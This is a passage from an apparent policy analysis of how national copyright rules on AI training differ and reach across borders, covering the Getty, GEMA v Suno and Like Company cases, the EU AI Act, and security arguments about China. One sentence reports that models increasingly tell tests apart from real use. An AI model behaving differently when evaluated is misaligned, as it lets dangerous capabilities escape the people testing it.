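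Supporters reply that they are only setting terms for their own market. The News Media Association says a company that wants access to UK customers "should comply with our laws". The company breaks no UK law by training in Texas, and it can still sell the model outside the UK. The EU already applies its privacy rules to foreign companies that serve people in Europe. Rättzén thinks the distinction between a condition of sale and a copyright rule is artificial when the condition repeats the rule. He has a point about the practical effect, since a model trained once under European rules would also be the one Americans use.

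A better reply is that leaving the differences in place also exports one country's law. If a company can train a model in Texas and sell it in Paris without restriction, American fair use law effectively determines whether French authors can refuse the use of their books to train AI models. This makes it hard to criticise only the stricter country for imposing its choices on others, but it doesn't show that those choices are better.

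Some proposals put more direct pressure on other governments. The draft Brazilian AI law that Rättzén examined would require developers to pay for training on copyrighted works, but only if the copyright owner lived in Brazil or in a country that gave equivalent protection. A government that wanted Brazilian royalties for its authors would have to offer similar rights at home.

### From copyright to safety

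The same reasoning can also apply to safety governance. Governments should find it relatively easy to agree on copyright, because they have had a treaty on it since 1886 and share most of its basic concepts. If they can't agree on what a developer may copy or must disclose, they may find it even harder to agree on how to test a dangerous model or who can stop its release.

The two subjects also overlap in practice because both depend on good records of training data. An author wants to know whether a developer copied her novel into a training dataset, and a safety regulator may want to know whether the same dataset contained instructions for making a pathogen. According to the News Media Association, AI companies have resisted detailed disclosure to copyright owners partly by claiming that it would create safety and security concerns. A long fight over disclosing records to authors could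 make companies less willing to show them to safety regulators.

Companies may also learn to play governments against each other. OpenAI's warning about innovation moving abroad is an early example. In the UK consultation, the trade body techUK said some of its members saw an exception with an opt-out as the "minimum bar necessary" to stay competitive with the EU and other countries. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to avoid the AI Act, describes how companies could process copyrighted works outside the EU and exploit uncertainty about how far EU law applies. A company that has won looser copyright rules by pointing to a more lenient country could well try the same argument against compulsory safety tests.

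Weak coordination could be harmful. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025. Testing before release had become less reliable because models more often distinguished tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. If each country sets its own tests, a developer could release a model first wherever the tests are weakest. People elsewhere might still be exposed to it, especially if the weights were public.

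Coordination has risks too. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments which act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. A common rule makes a mistake more serious because every country would make it, and treaties are slow to amend.

The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't attribute the lack of binding safety rules to copyright disputes. Its 2025 edition discussed copyright, but the 2026 edition omitted it to focus on risks from the most capable systems. The claim that disputes over data make safety agreements less likely is therefore a plausible inference that needs separate evidence.

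### What this view predicts

If copyright law drives where developers train AI models, they should do more training in permissive countries than in strict ones. They already do, but this is weak evidence that copyright is the reason, because the United States, a permissive country, also has most of the leading AI companies and a great deal of computing power. The News Media Association says that energy costs, skills, computing power and finance matter more to AI investment than copyright does. That counts against the claim that strict countries lose training, but not against the claim that authors in those countries lose protection.

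Changes in the law would test this argument better. If the argument is right, broad US court rulings against OpenAI would lead developers to start moving large training runs to countries such as Singapore or Israel, which Rättzén describes as friendly to data mining. A country that loosened its rules would gain training that similar countries didn't. And if the EU enforced a market-access condition, developers would either respect European opt-outs in all their training or withhold models from the EU.

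If legal differences hinder cooperation on AI safety, countries with very different training rules, such as the UK and the United States, would find it harder to agree on testing than countries with similar rules. Governments would also delay or weaken safety agreements during copyright disputes, and negotiators would sometimes cite those disputes as a reason. This part of the case is probably wrong if the UK and the United States cooperate on testing while they disagree about training data, or if safety talks fail mainly over military rivalry.

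## The case that the legal differences can stand

People give three reasons for leaving the differences between national copyright rules in place. Some want the United States to keep permissive training rules for national security, whatever other countries decide. Others think the rules are already more alike than the lawsuits suggest. Still others value the variety because governments can learn from each other's experiments. The arguments don't depend on each other, and in places they conflict.

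### Training data and national security

OpenAI (2025) made the security argument in March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for a national AI plan. It credited fair use with much of America's success in attracting AI start-ups and investment. It warned that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted data, and that if American companies could not rely on fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

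OpenAI called the Chinese advantage "copyright arbitrage", though unlike ordinary regulatory arbitrage, it doesn't require anyone to move. In OpenAI's account, Chinese developers ignore foreign copyright while American developers obey it, so whenever a democracy tightens its copyright law, China benefits. OpenAI adds that authors gain little in return, because Chinese developers use their books anyway. But an author is better off if American companies pay her, even if Chinese companies don't. Still, a country that restricts only its own developers could well end up with weaker models and almost as much copying.

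President Trump put the point more bluntly in a speech on 23 July 2025. He said that paying for every article or book an AI system learns from was "not doable" and that "China's not doing it", according to the transcript in the Institute for Policy Innovation's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*. He accepted that AI companies can't copy or plagiarise an article. He also said that the United States was leading China "very substantially", though four months earlier OpenAI had described the lead as narrow and shrinking. Either way, American companies had built that lead while authors were suing them over training. Legal uncertainty alone hadn't ended it, though a broad defeat in court still might.

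The fullest version of the argument is Hwang and Levine's *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle* (2025). The United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, they write, but lawsuits could cut off the data those machines need. They cite an estimate that developers will run out of new human-written public text between 2026 and 2032, which would make any works lost to copyright claims hard to replace. They consider licensing everything impractical, because nobody can measure what each work contributes to a model and a huge number of creators would have to accept the same price. They expect developers to leave for legally safer countries, such as Japan, Singapore or Israel, if the courts rule against AI companies.

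Hwang and Levine call such an exodus a gift to China. It would hurt the United States, but a laboratory that moved to Tokyo would still be in an allied country. Part of their case has little to do with copyright. They describe Chinese officials opening public datasets, setting up data exchanges and training people to label data, while American agencies keep most of their records on paper in boxes. The US government could scan its own records without taking any rights from authors.

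Ross Intelligence, the legal search company that Thomson Reuters sued, brought the security argument into court. Its opening brief to the Third Circuit said the ruling against it "risks ending the American lead in AI development", Law360 reported. In March 2026, Ross sent the judges a letter about two new filings by Anthropic against the Pentagon. Ross said the filings confirmed that a finding of fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, because the government "heavily relies on AI models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026).

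The letter shows how loosely the argument can be applied. Anthropic was challenging the government's decision to label it a national security risk. The government applied that label after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That dispute is evidence that the military wants Claude, but it has almost no bearing on whether Ross could copy Westlaw's headnotes. When the Third Circuit ruled against Ross that September, Montgomery-Reeves began by rejecting Ross's attempt to present the case as being about the future of AI legal technology.

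### How free Chinese developers are

Chinese developers face some real limits on training data, although the security argument depends on the premise that they face none. These limits include the Interim Measures' rules and the lawsuits against Xiaohongshu and MiniMax. Hwang and Levine acknowledge the Measures but point out that models for research and industry are exempt if they aren't offered to the public in China. Chinese developers must also filter out politically unacceptable material, a restriction that American developers don't have.

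China may not strictly enforce its rules on training data. In an early paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate book site, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Libraries Are Forbidden Fruit for AI Companies. But at What Cost?*. Hwang and Levine think this technically broke Chinese rules, and infer that the authorities care more about what a chatbot says than about whose books it was trained on.

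This view of the authorities' priorities is probably right, but the e-books don't show that Chinese developers had better access to data. Anthropic downloaded roughly seven times as many pirated books, and Meta used pirate sites too. The difference came afterwards, when Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, far more than the Ultraman awards in China.

Chinese courts may also prove lenient. *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence* (Lou, 2025) compares Chinese and American cases. Lou searched a Chinese legal database and found only one decision that discussed fair use and AI at any length, the Hangzhou Ultraman case. The platform hadn't invoked fair use, but the court considered it anyway and suggested that training could qualify. Accounts differ on which court made the remark; Lou attributes it to the trial court and reports that the appeal judges declined to discuss the question. In August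 2025 China's State Council, the central government, called for copyright rules "adapted to AI development", which also points towards leniency.

Enforcement is weak in the EU as well as in China. According to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025), the EU relies on providers to describe how they filter their training data, and its regulator checks the filtering only after somebody reports or detects an infringement. Chinese developers' access to data isn't "unfettered", since it is subject to political filtering and to legal rules, although those rules have been little enforced so far.

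Even if their access is better, the security argument fails unless requiring developers to license the disputed works would make American models dangerously worse. Neither OpenAI nor Hwang and Levine offer a measurement of this effect. A useful test would compare how models trained with and without those works perform on tasks that matter to the military.

Such evidence should come from someone with less to gain. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for the same policies before DeepSeek became widely known. Hwang and Levine don't work for an AI developer, but they aren't neutral. Hwang signed the brief that the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a non-profit policy group, filed in support of Ross, and Levine is a research fellow at the foundation. The brief states that neither side in the case paid for it. This doesn't make the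 argument false, but most of the people making it so far had already reached the same conclusion about copyright for other reasons.

Rightsholders also make a security argument. The Copyright Alliance's *Five Problems with Foreign Government AI Copyright Proposals* argues that weakening copyright would eventually weaken AI, because developers need a continuing supply of good new writing and pictures. The Alliance has an obvious interest too, and its argument is stronger over decades than over the next few years, since developers can already train on existing books.

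### One principle, different conditions

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Global Copyright Risks for AI Training* (2025), the legal scholar Anupam Chander compares the rules on training in the EU, the United States, Japan and China. He finds that all four accept the general principle of exempting AI training from copyright liability, but disagree on how to do so and on what conditions. He also finds a "surprisingly high risk" in the United States, because many AI companies have used pirate libraries and no American statute protects them if a court rejects fair use.

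Sag and Yu (2025), in *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider survey that included the UK, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They give three causes: copyright everywhere protects expression but not ideas, competition over AI discourages strict bans, and governments tend to copy each other's compromises, which they call a "race to the middle".

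The Foundation for American Innovation's brief for Ross illustrates the distinction between ideas and expression with two hiking apps. One extracts the routes from published guidebooks and shows only the trails on a map, while the other also reprints the guidebooks' descriptions. The brief argues that the first app takes only facts, and that Ross did the same when it learned which passages answer which legal questions. Ross lost anyway, so a developer in the United States can extract only unprotected information and still lose if its product replaces the original.

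Chander's principle is also too general to settle whether a company can use a particular set of works. Almost any country could agree that some training should be lawful in some circumstances. The UK, for example, allows it for non-commercial research. Suppose a company wants to train a commercial image generator on 100,000 photographs that are free to view online, and the owners of 20,000 have opted out in machine-readable form. In the EU, it could use the other 80,000 without permission if the mining exception covers training. Japan's exception, in force since 2019, has no opt-out and lets AI companies use works without paying, according to CEPA's *Confronting the AI Copyright Crunch*, so the company could probably use all 100,000 there. In the UK, it would need a licence for every photograph.

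In this example, Europe and Japan differ over 20,000 photographs. If most rightsholders opted out, the two jurisdictions would differ over most of the collection without either changing its law. The size of the difference therefore depends partly on how many rightsholders opt out.

Kochetkov reports that other scholars see the EU and the United States diverging sharply, because the EU has a written exception while American judges decide case by case. Their view and Chander's can both be true, since Chander compares the basic principle and they compare legal methods. In method, the United States looks more like China than like Europe. Lou describes both countries as choosing to "wait and see" while their courts work out the limits, which does not fit well with the idea of a contest between a law-abiding America and a lawless China.

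Events since 2025 give the convergence argument mixed support. Sag and Yu warned that American litigation could upset the trend, and Ross has since lost its appeal. The UK is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the differences are disappearing on their own. It looked ready to join the race to the middle until its government withdrew support for an opt-out.

### National rules as experiments

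Those who favor letting national rules differ can also cite the British episode. The UK Government dropped its preferred option, the opt-out, 15 months after proposing it. Had the opt-out been in a treaty, the government would have needed other countries' agreement to change course. Nobody yet knows which training rule works best, and if every country adopted the same rule, there would be no other to compare it with.

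Some lawmakers and lawyers already study foreign rules when considering what their own should be. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper for a hearing on AI and copyright mentions approaches from the EU, Japan and Australia. When the Singapore Academy of Law wrote *Reform of copyright infringement in light of generative AI* (2026), no claim about generative AI had reached Singapore's High Court, so the Academy used lawsuits from other countries to work out what claims might arise in Singapore and whether the law there needed reform.

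In theory, international law limits how far countries may experiment. Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* says that a blanket permission for industrial-scale commercial training, which is one reading of Japan's law, "sits uneasily" with the first part of the three-step test. But governments have had little reason to fear the test so far.

Rightsholders have a stronger objection, which is that the harm from permissive rules falls on them. An illustrator in Lyon can't vote in Japan, but a company in Tokyo can train on her pictures under Japanese law. If Japan later decides that its exception was a mistake, repealing it won't remove what existing models learned from her work. A country that starts with strict rules can still relax them later. Caution also does harm, because people go without useful models in the meantime, but that harm doesn't fall on one profession.

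The experiment may also be a poor one, because if developers can train in Japan and sell in France, French officials can't tell whether falling incomes among French illustrators result from French law or Japanese law. To learn much, governments would have to track creators' earnings and AI investment, and set a date for reconsidering the rule. Reading about other countries' lawsuits, as the Singapore Academy did, helps in drafting a statute but provides little evidence of who gained and who lost.

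### Negotiating safety separately

Supporters of letting national rules differ don't think countries need the same copyright rules to agree on AI safety. A safety tester can examine how a finished model behaves without knowing who held the rights to the books it was trained on. Governments can also tolerate copyright disputes for a long time. The United States kept trading and negotiating with Europe throughout their WTO dispute over music played in bars.

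OpenAI's submission also separates copyright from security cooperation. It proposed a "Compact for AI" among the United States and its allies, with common standards for safeguarding data centres and the technology. It also asked the US government to coordinate standards for testing advanced models for national security risks. Neither proposal requires another country to adopt fair use.

But the submission also supports the fear that a company that wins looser copyright rules will use the same argument against safety rules. OpenAI listed "regulatory arbitrage" next to copyright arbitrage among China's advantages, and blamed it on laws proposed by individual American states. It asked for companies that joined a voluntary federal scheme to be exempt from state rules on the security of advanced models, citing California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill, as an example of such rules. OpenAI used competition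 with China to argue for looser rules on both copyright and safety, though negotiators may still be able to keep the two apart.

### What they predict, and where the two sides disagree

The three arguments lead to different predictions about where companies will train their models. Hwang and Levine predict that developers will leave the United States if they lose in court, which is close to what Rättzén expects to happen in strict countries, but they want the United States to respond by loosening its law. If Chander and Sag and Yu are right about convergence, few companies should move, because they would gain less and less by it. Supporters of experiments can accept some movement and would learn from it, provided that differences in computing power, energy and skilled staff don't hide the effect of copyright.

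If the security argument is right, the United States and its allies can agree on safety standards without settling copyright, while rivalry will make talks with China difficult. If the rules are converging, copyright should cause less and less friction in any talks. Supporters of experiments expect that the outcome of safety talks won't depend on copyright, even if the copyright rules stay far apart.

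Those who want the legal differences closed and those who would let them stand disagree on four points:

1. Whether a country's law can reach a model trained abroad. The European Parliament wants EU copyright rules to do so, while OpenAI wants Washington to stop other countries "from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms". Chander raises the same question from the developer's side, according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, by asking whether a company could train where this is permitted and then deploy the model elsewhere without liability.
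2. Whether copyright law changes where companies train their models. If it doesn't, strict countries have less to fear from keeping their rules, and the warnings from Hwang and Levine lose much of their force.
3. Whether companies in one country may train their models on the outputs of another country's models, which is known as distillation. A common rule could give providers the same remedy everywhere. Without one, they have to rely on contracts, technical barriers and their own governments. OpenAI is in an awkward position here, because it wants the freedom to learn from other people's works and also wants protection against "IP theft by the PRC".
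4. Whether copyright disputes obstruct agreements on AI safety. One side expects distrust over training data to spread to safety talks, and the other expects governments to keep the two apart.

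## Can a country's law reach a model trained abroad?

A British photographer can't use UK copyright law against copying in Virginia, even if the company that copied her pictures sells its model in London. Claimants and lawmakers have tried three ways around this. Claimants have argued that the model's weights are themselves an illegal copy, which someone imports by bringing them into the country. Lawmakers have made respect for local copyright a condition of selling the model. Claimants have also sued over the text or pictures that local users receive, without relying on the training. In July 2026, a court in Munich went further and ruled directly on training in the United States.

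### Getty's import claim

According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK, and it dropped a database rights claim for similar reasons. Its main remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had imported an illegal copy of its photographs.

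Sections 22 and 23 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which suit pirated books and records, prohibit traders from importing, selling or distributing an "infringing copy" if they know or have reason to believe that it is infringing. A copy made legally abroad still counts as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty relied on this rule in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026). It asked the court to suppose that Stability had produced the model's weights in the UK, where no exception covers commercial training, so that the actual location of the servers would not matter.

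The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an "article" under the import rules can be intangible, as Wilkins reports, so model weights can qualify. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy, because the model doesn't store Getty's photographs and never has, even though Stability's engineers needed copies of them to train it.

Getty is appealing on this point and, according to Tobitt, argues that an article can be an infringing copy without ever having contained a copy, as long as making it would have involved infringement. This may stretch the word "copy" too far. Suppose a bakery photocopies a whole cookbook to train its staff, shreds the photocopies and exports its cakes. On Getty's reading, the cakes might be infringing copies too. Getty can fairly answer that the weights depend much more on its photographs than a cake does on a photocopy, but the judge's reading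 still fits the statute better.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. UK law on commercial training is so strict that, if Getty wins, most large commercial models could become infringing copies as soon as their weights reach the UK. A Getty win might still leave the UK without a direct ruling on training that takes place there. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* notes that the judge stated in her order that the court had not decided the withdrawn training claim.

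A win would also have little effect on a provider that keeps its weights on a server in Virginia and sends only pictures to London, because it is hard to see what article the provider has imported. Companies that publish their weights or install them in British data centres would face much greater legal risk.

At trial, Getty succeeded only on claims about outputs. CMS describes a narrow set of trade mark findings about old versions of Stable Diffusion, which had reproduced Getty and iStock watermarks in some pictures.

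### Songs inside a model

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, won its case against OpenAI in a Munich regional court on 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment. GEMA had sued over lyrics by nine German authors, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026), and the court treated the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model.

The same court developed this reasoning on 31 July 2026 in *GEMA v Suno*. Suno is an American service that generates songs from a short description. The case involved six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5", according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*. GEMA gave Suno prompts with a song's title, lyrics and musical style, and received songs it called "confusingly similar" to the originals. Suno objected that GEMA had engineered the results, repeating some prompts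 more than 100 times. The court found the prompts simple and open-ended, so it attributed the results to the model rather than to GEMA.

Suno also argued that its weights hold only general statistical patterns. The judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Both formats discard some detail, but an MP3 of "Daddy Cool" is still a copy of the song. Because Suno had stored versions of its model on German servers, the court found that there were copies in Germany, regardless of where the model was trained.

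The Freelance, published by a branch of a British journalists' union, says that the Munich ruling directly contradicts the Getty judgment. The conflict may be smaller. The English judge decided that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's photographs, while the Munich judges had evidence that Suno's model could reproduce the songs. An English judge with similar evidence might well have found a copy too. Such evidence can be found for image generators, as the near-identical portrait of Ann Graham Lotz shows.

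Arguments based on memorisation mostly help the owners of famous works. A model is more likely to memorise a song that appears many times in its training data, and "Daddy Cool" probably appears far more often than any amateur songwriter's work. If the weights contain no recoverable trace of an amateur's song, she can't argue in Munich or London that they are a copy of it.

### German judges apply American fair use

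In the Suno case, the Munich court held Suno liable for the copies on German servers and also for the training itself, which had taken place in the United States. Bristows calls this the first European ruling to find that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany.

The judges respected territoriality in one sense, by applying US rather than German law to the copying in America. They spent 30 pages working out for themselves whether Suno's training was fair use, and concluded that it wasn't. They distinguished the Californian rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta, where the plaintiffs had shown neither similar outputs nor market harm. Suno's songs were substantially similar to the originals, and the court thought people could listen to them instead. Suno had also obtained the music from YouTube by circumventing its protection against downloads.

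The German judges' reasoning about American law has held up fairly well, though they could easily have misjudged that law. Two months later, the Third Circuit also relied heavily on substitution when it ruled against Ross Intelligence.

The decision has a limited effect on the differences between national rules. If American law permits the training, a Munich court applying American law has to permit it too. For copying done in the US, GEMA could therefore hold Suno to US rules in a German court, but not to the EU's opt-out. This part of the ruling adds no legal risk for a developer that trains in a permissive country and follows that country's rules.

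Few other claimants could copy GEMA's approach. The court took jurisdiction over the American training under a German statute on collecting societies, which it read as excluding other rightsholders such as publishers and record labels. The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training "within the territory of the United States of America", but GEMA would probably need an American court to enforce that order. An American judge may not welcome a German ruling on fair use while Universal and Sony are suing Suno over the same question in the US. The parts of the judgment about Germany, including a ban on offering the model there, are easier to enforce. Suno can still appeal the whole judgment.

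### A condition of selling in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies to models offered in the EU, even if they were trained elsewhere. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, particularly with rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office.

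The EU AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of training data raises no great difficulty for models trained abroad, since governments often require foreign manufacturers to disclose what is in a product. More controversial is the requirement to have a copyright policy, which Recital 106 says applies wherever the training took place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* says the recital is meant to stop any provider from gaining "a competitive advantage in the Union market" by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

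A recital is part of a law's preamble. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that recitals help interpret the articles but don't have the same legal force, and that Article 53 itself contains nothing about training abroad.

Quintais (2025) makes the fuller objection in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. Copyright is territorial, while the AI Act governs any model available to users in the EU, and the recital is meant to join the two. Quintais says in MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) that joining them this way creates more confusion than clarity.

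A French newspaper can opt out of the EU copyright exception that would otherwise let AI developers copy its website. But a developer that copies the site in Texas doesn't need the exception, because EU copyright law doesn't apply there. The developer could adopt a policy promising full compliance with EU copyright law, ignore the opt-out, and truthfully say it had broken no EU copyright rule.

The Commission could answer that the developer must have the policy because it sells in the EU, not because of anything it did in Texas. The developer's reading would also give the duty very little effect, since companies train most large models outside Europe.

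Quintais seems right about copyright, and the European Commission would probably have the stronger argument about the AI Act. The two positions are compatible because a developer could break the Act by ignoring the newspaper's opt-out without infringing the newspaper's copyright. The newspaper would then depend on a regulator, because it couldn't sue for infringement and the Act gives it no claim of its own.

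The Commission, rather than national authorities, enforces these duties through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which may be the more serious threat. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

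The judges in the Suno case held that a provider can comply with Article 53 of the EU AI Act and still be liable for copyright infringement. They found that the Act's transparency duties exist to make enforcement easier for rightsholders.

If the Commission fined a provider for ignoring opt-outs during training in Texas, the provider would almost certainly challenge the fine in the EU's courts. That challenge would be the most direct way to find out how much legal weight recital 106 carries. The fine might be hard to defend if the provider had a written policy and had published its summary, because the Commission would have to rely on the recital to show that the policy was inadequate.

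### Baroness Kidron's version

Baroness Kidron's amendments to the UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill would have avoided the argument about recitals by writing the condition into the statute. Parliament passed the Bill without them, so a foreign developer can sell a model in the UK without showing that its training would have been lawful there. If Getty wins its appeal, the import rules could have a similar effect to the amendments. But copyright owners, not a regulator, would enforce the rules through lawsuits, and they would have to prove that the seller knew or had reason to believe that the weights were infringing. Companies would have a strong case for asking Parliament to change the law, since the import rules were not designed for AI models and the government is still considering what to do about training.

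### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The third approach looks only at what users receive. This is the main issue in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company runs Hungarian websites that earn money from advertising. In July 2023, one of them published a free article about Kozsó, a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton.

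Someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini described a special 25-by-15-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and reported critics' fears that the dolphins wouldn't adapt, none of which was in the article.

Like Company sued in Hungary, claiming that Google had infringed its rights from June 2023 to May 2024, both by training on its articles and through the answers of Google's chatbot. It relies on the right of press publishers established in the EU, under the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, to control how online services use their publications. It doesn't claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

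Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court, published his Opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates General give the judges independent advice before they decide a case.

#### What Szpunar says about training

Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also doesn't think that training is an "online use" of a press publication, the only use the publishers' right covers. He discusses training anyway in case the judges find it useful, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

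He concludes that training involves copying protected works, but that the exception for text and data mining generally permits the copying. He bases this on the exception's wording, context and purpose. The wording is broad, and adjusting a model's weights to fit its training examples comes close to the directive's definition of mining.

Szpunar then checks the result against the three-step test from the Berne Convention. He considers training a special case that neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms their owners. The difficult part is the money that owners might have earned. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue (Schrepel 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). But he also says that copyright doesn't protect against competition as such, and that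 licensing works one by one would be expensive. Judge Chhabria, who thought that market dilution could often defeat fair use in the United States, would probably give the lost sales more weight.

KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) sets out two limits on the permission. Developers can't take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or circumvent technical protection. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, which for Szpunar include robots.txt files and Google-Extended, Google's signal for refusing AI uses. He thinks ordinary terms of service could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. That would help photographers like Robert Kneschke, whose reliance on a website's terms failed in Hamburg. Rightsholders would use the training summary required by Article 53 to check whether a developer respected an opt-out.

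The Opinion also separately addresses whether EU law can protect against training abroad. Szpunar had already asked Google about the place of training and the law that applied to it at the March 2026 hearing. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, found one line of his questioning "particularly problematic" and wondered whether the case would end the usual separation between what goes into a model and what comes out.

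*Like Company* is still unlikely to settle the question of training abroad. Szpunar discusses it among the hypothetical matters, and the Court's summary of his Opinion omits it. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they have no reason to rule on it. They would probably not address the Munich court's views on memorisation either, although Bristows had expected them to.

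#### His test for chatbot answers

Szpunar advises the judges to rule on the Gemini chatbot's answers. He thinks the publishers' right can apply to those answers without breaching territoriality, wherever Google trained the model. Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation, so it fetches articles from the web when a user asks about the news. He considers this an online use of those articles.

The right protects the way a publisher has written an article but not the facts in it, since its purpose is to protect the publisher's investment and not to give anyone a monopoly on news. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), whether a chatbot infringes the publisher's right to control copying depends on two factors:

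1. How the chatbot got the article. It can infringe if it gained access unlawfully, for example by circumventing a paywall or another effective technical measure against scraping.
2. What the answer takes from the article. It can infringe if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

In Rijo's account, a chatbot's answer can be a legal problem either because it follows an article too closely or because the chatbot got around a paywall to read it. Suppose a Paris newspaper publishes a free article about the city's budget. A chatbot may report the figures from it. But if the chatbot retells the article paragraph by paragraph, with the same examples and turns of phrase, the answer could be a problem even if it changes some of the words. If the chatbot got around a paywall to read the article, even a short answer with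 only the figures could be a problem.

Publishers also have a right to control who makes their articles available to the public. Szpunar thinks a chatbot generally infringes this right if its answers on a subject systematically reproduce an article's form of expression to the same extent, so a single close paraphrase probably wouldn't be enough.

The provider is responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken suitable measures to prevent them credibly and effectively. Szpunar doesn't specify the measures. KIberblick suggests instructing the model not to quote, limiting the length of borrowed passages and comparing answers with the originals. Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles free to read implicitly agree to their use by chatbots.

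Like Company's own example probably fails the test, because the article was free and the answer contained so much invented material that it can hardly have replaced the original. Google is safer when Gemini gets the story wrong than when it retells it closely, which is slightly strange, but the publishers' right isn't meant to guarantee accuracy. Szpunar also thinks that Google seems to have taken appropriate measures. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents the Opinion as bad news for the company. That is fair for chatbot answers, but most of what Szpunar says about training is good for Google.

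#### Can publishers say no?

Schrepel criticises the economics behind the Opinion. By his count, 34 of its 239 points make some claim about the market, and 18 of those cite no source. Szpunar says his test leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news articles and publishers can block scraping. But he accepts that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search results.

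Schrepel thinks this undermines the claim about bargaining. A publisher that refuses to deal could lose the search traffic that brings most of its readers, while Google could answer from another publisher's article. According to KIberblick, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a new common signal in robots.txt files, but the signal covers training, not live retrieval.

Schrepel's objection suggests that the test may help publishers less than Szpunar expects, because a small website like Like Company's, which depends on visitors and advertising, is the kind of publisher least able to block Google. The objection doesn't show that Szpunar has misread the directive, and Schrepel accepts that many of the unsourced claims are standard. Competition law may be a better remedy for small publishers that can't block Google. According to Schrepel, the Commission had opened an investigation into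 the same conduct eleven months before the Opinion, and Szpunar doesn't mention it.

The Opinion doesn't bind the judges, though they often follow such advice. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation, and the Court has not set a date for its judgment. Once the Court rules, the Hungarian court will have to decide the dispute in line with the judgment, and other courts in the EU will have to follow it when they face a similar problem.

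### One model in London, Paris and Shanghai

Suppose an American company trains a chatbot in Oregon to answer questions about the news and draw pictures. The training data includes a British agency's photographs, articles from a Paris newspaper that has opted out, and stills from a Chinese cartoon. An American court has ruled that the training was fair use. The company now sells the chatbot in London, Paris and Shanghai.

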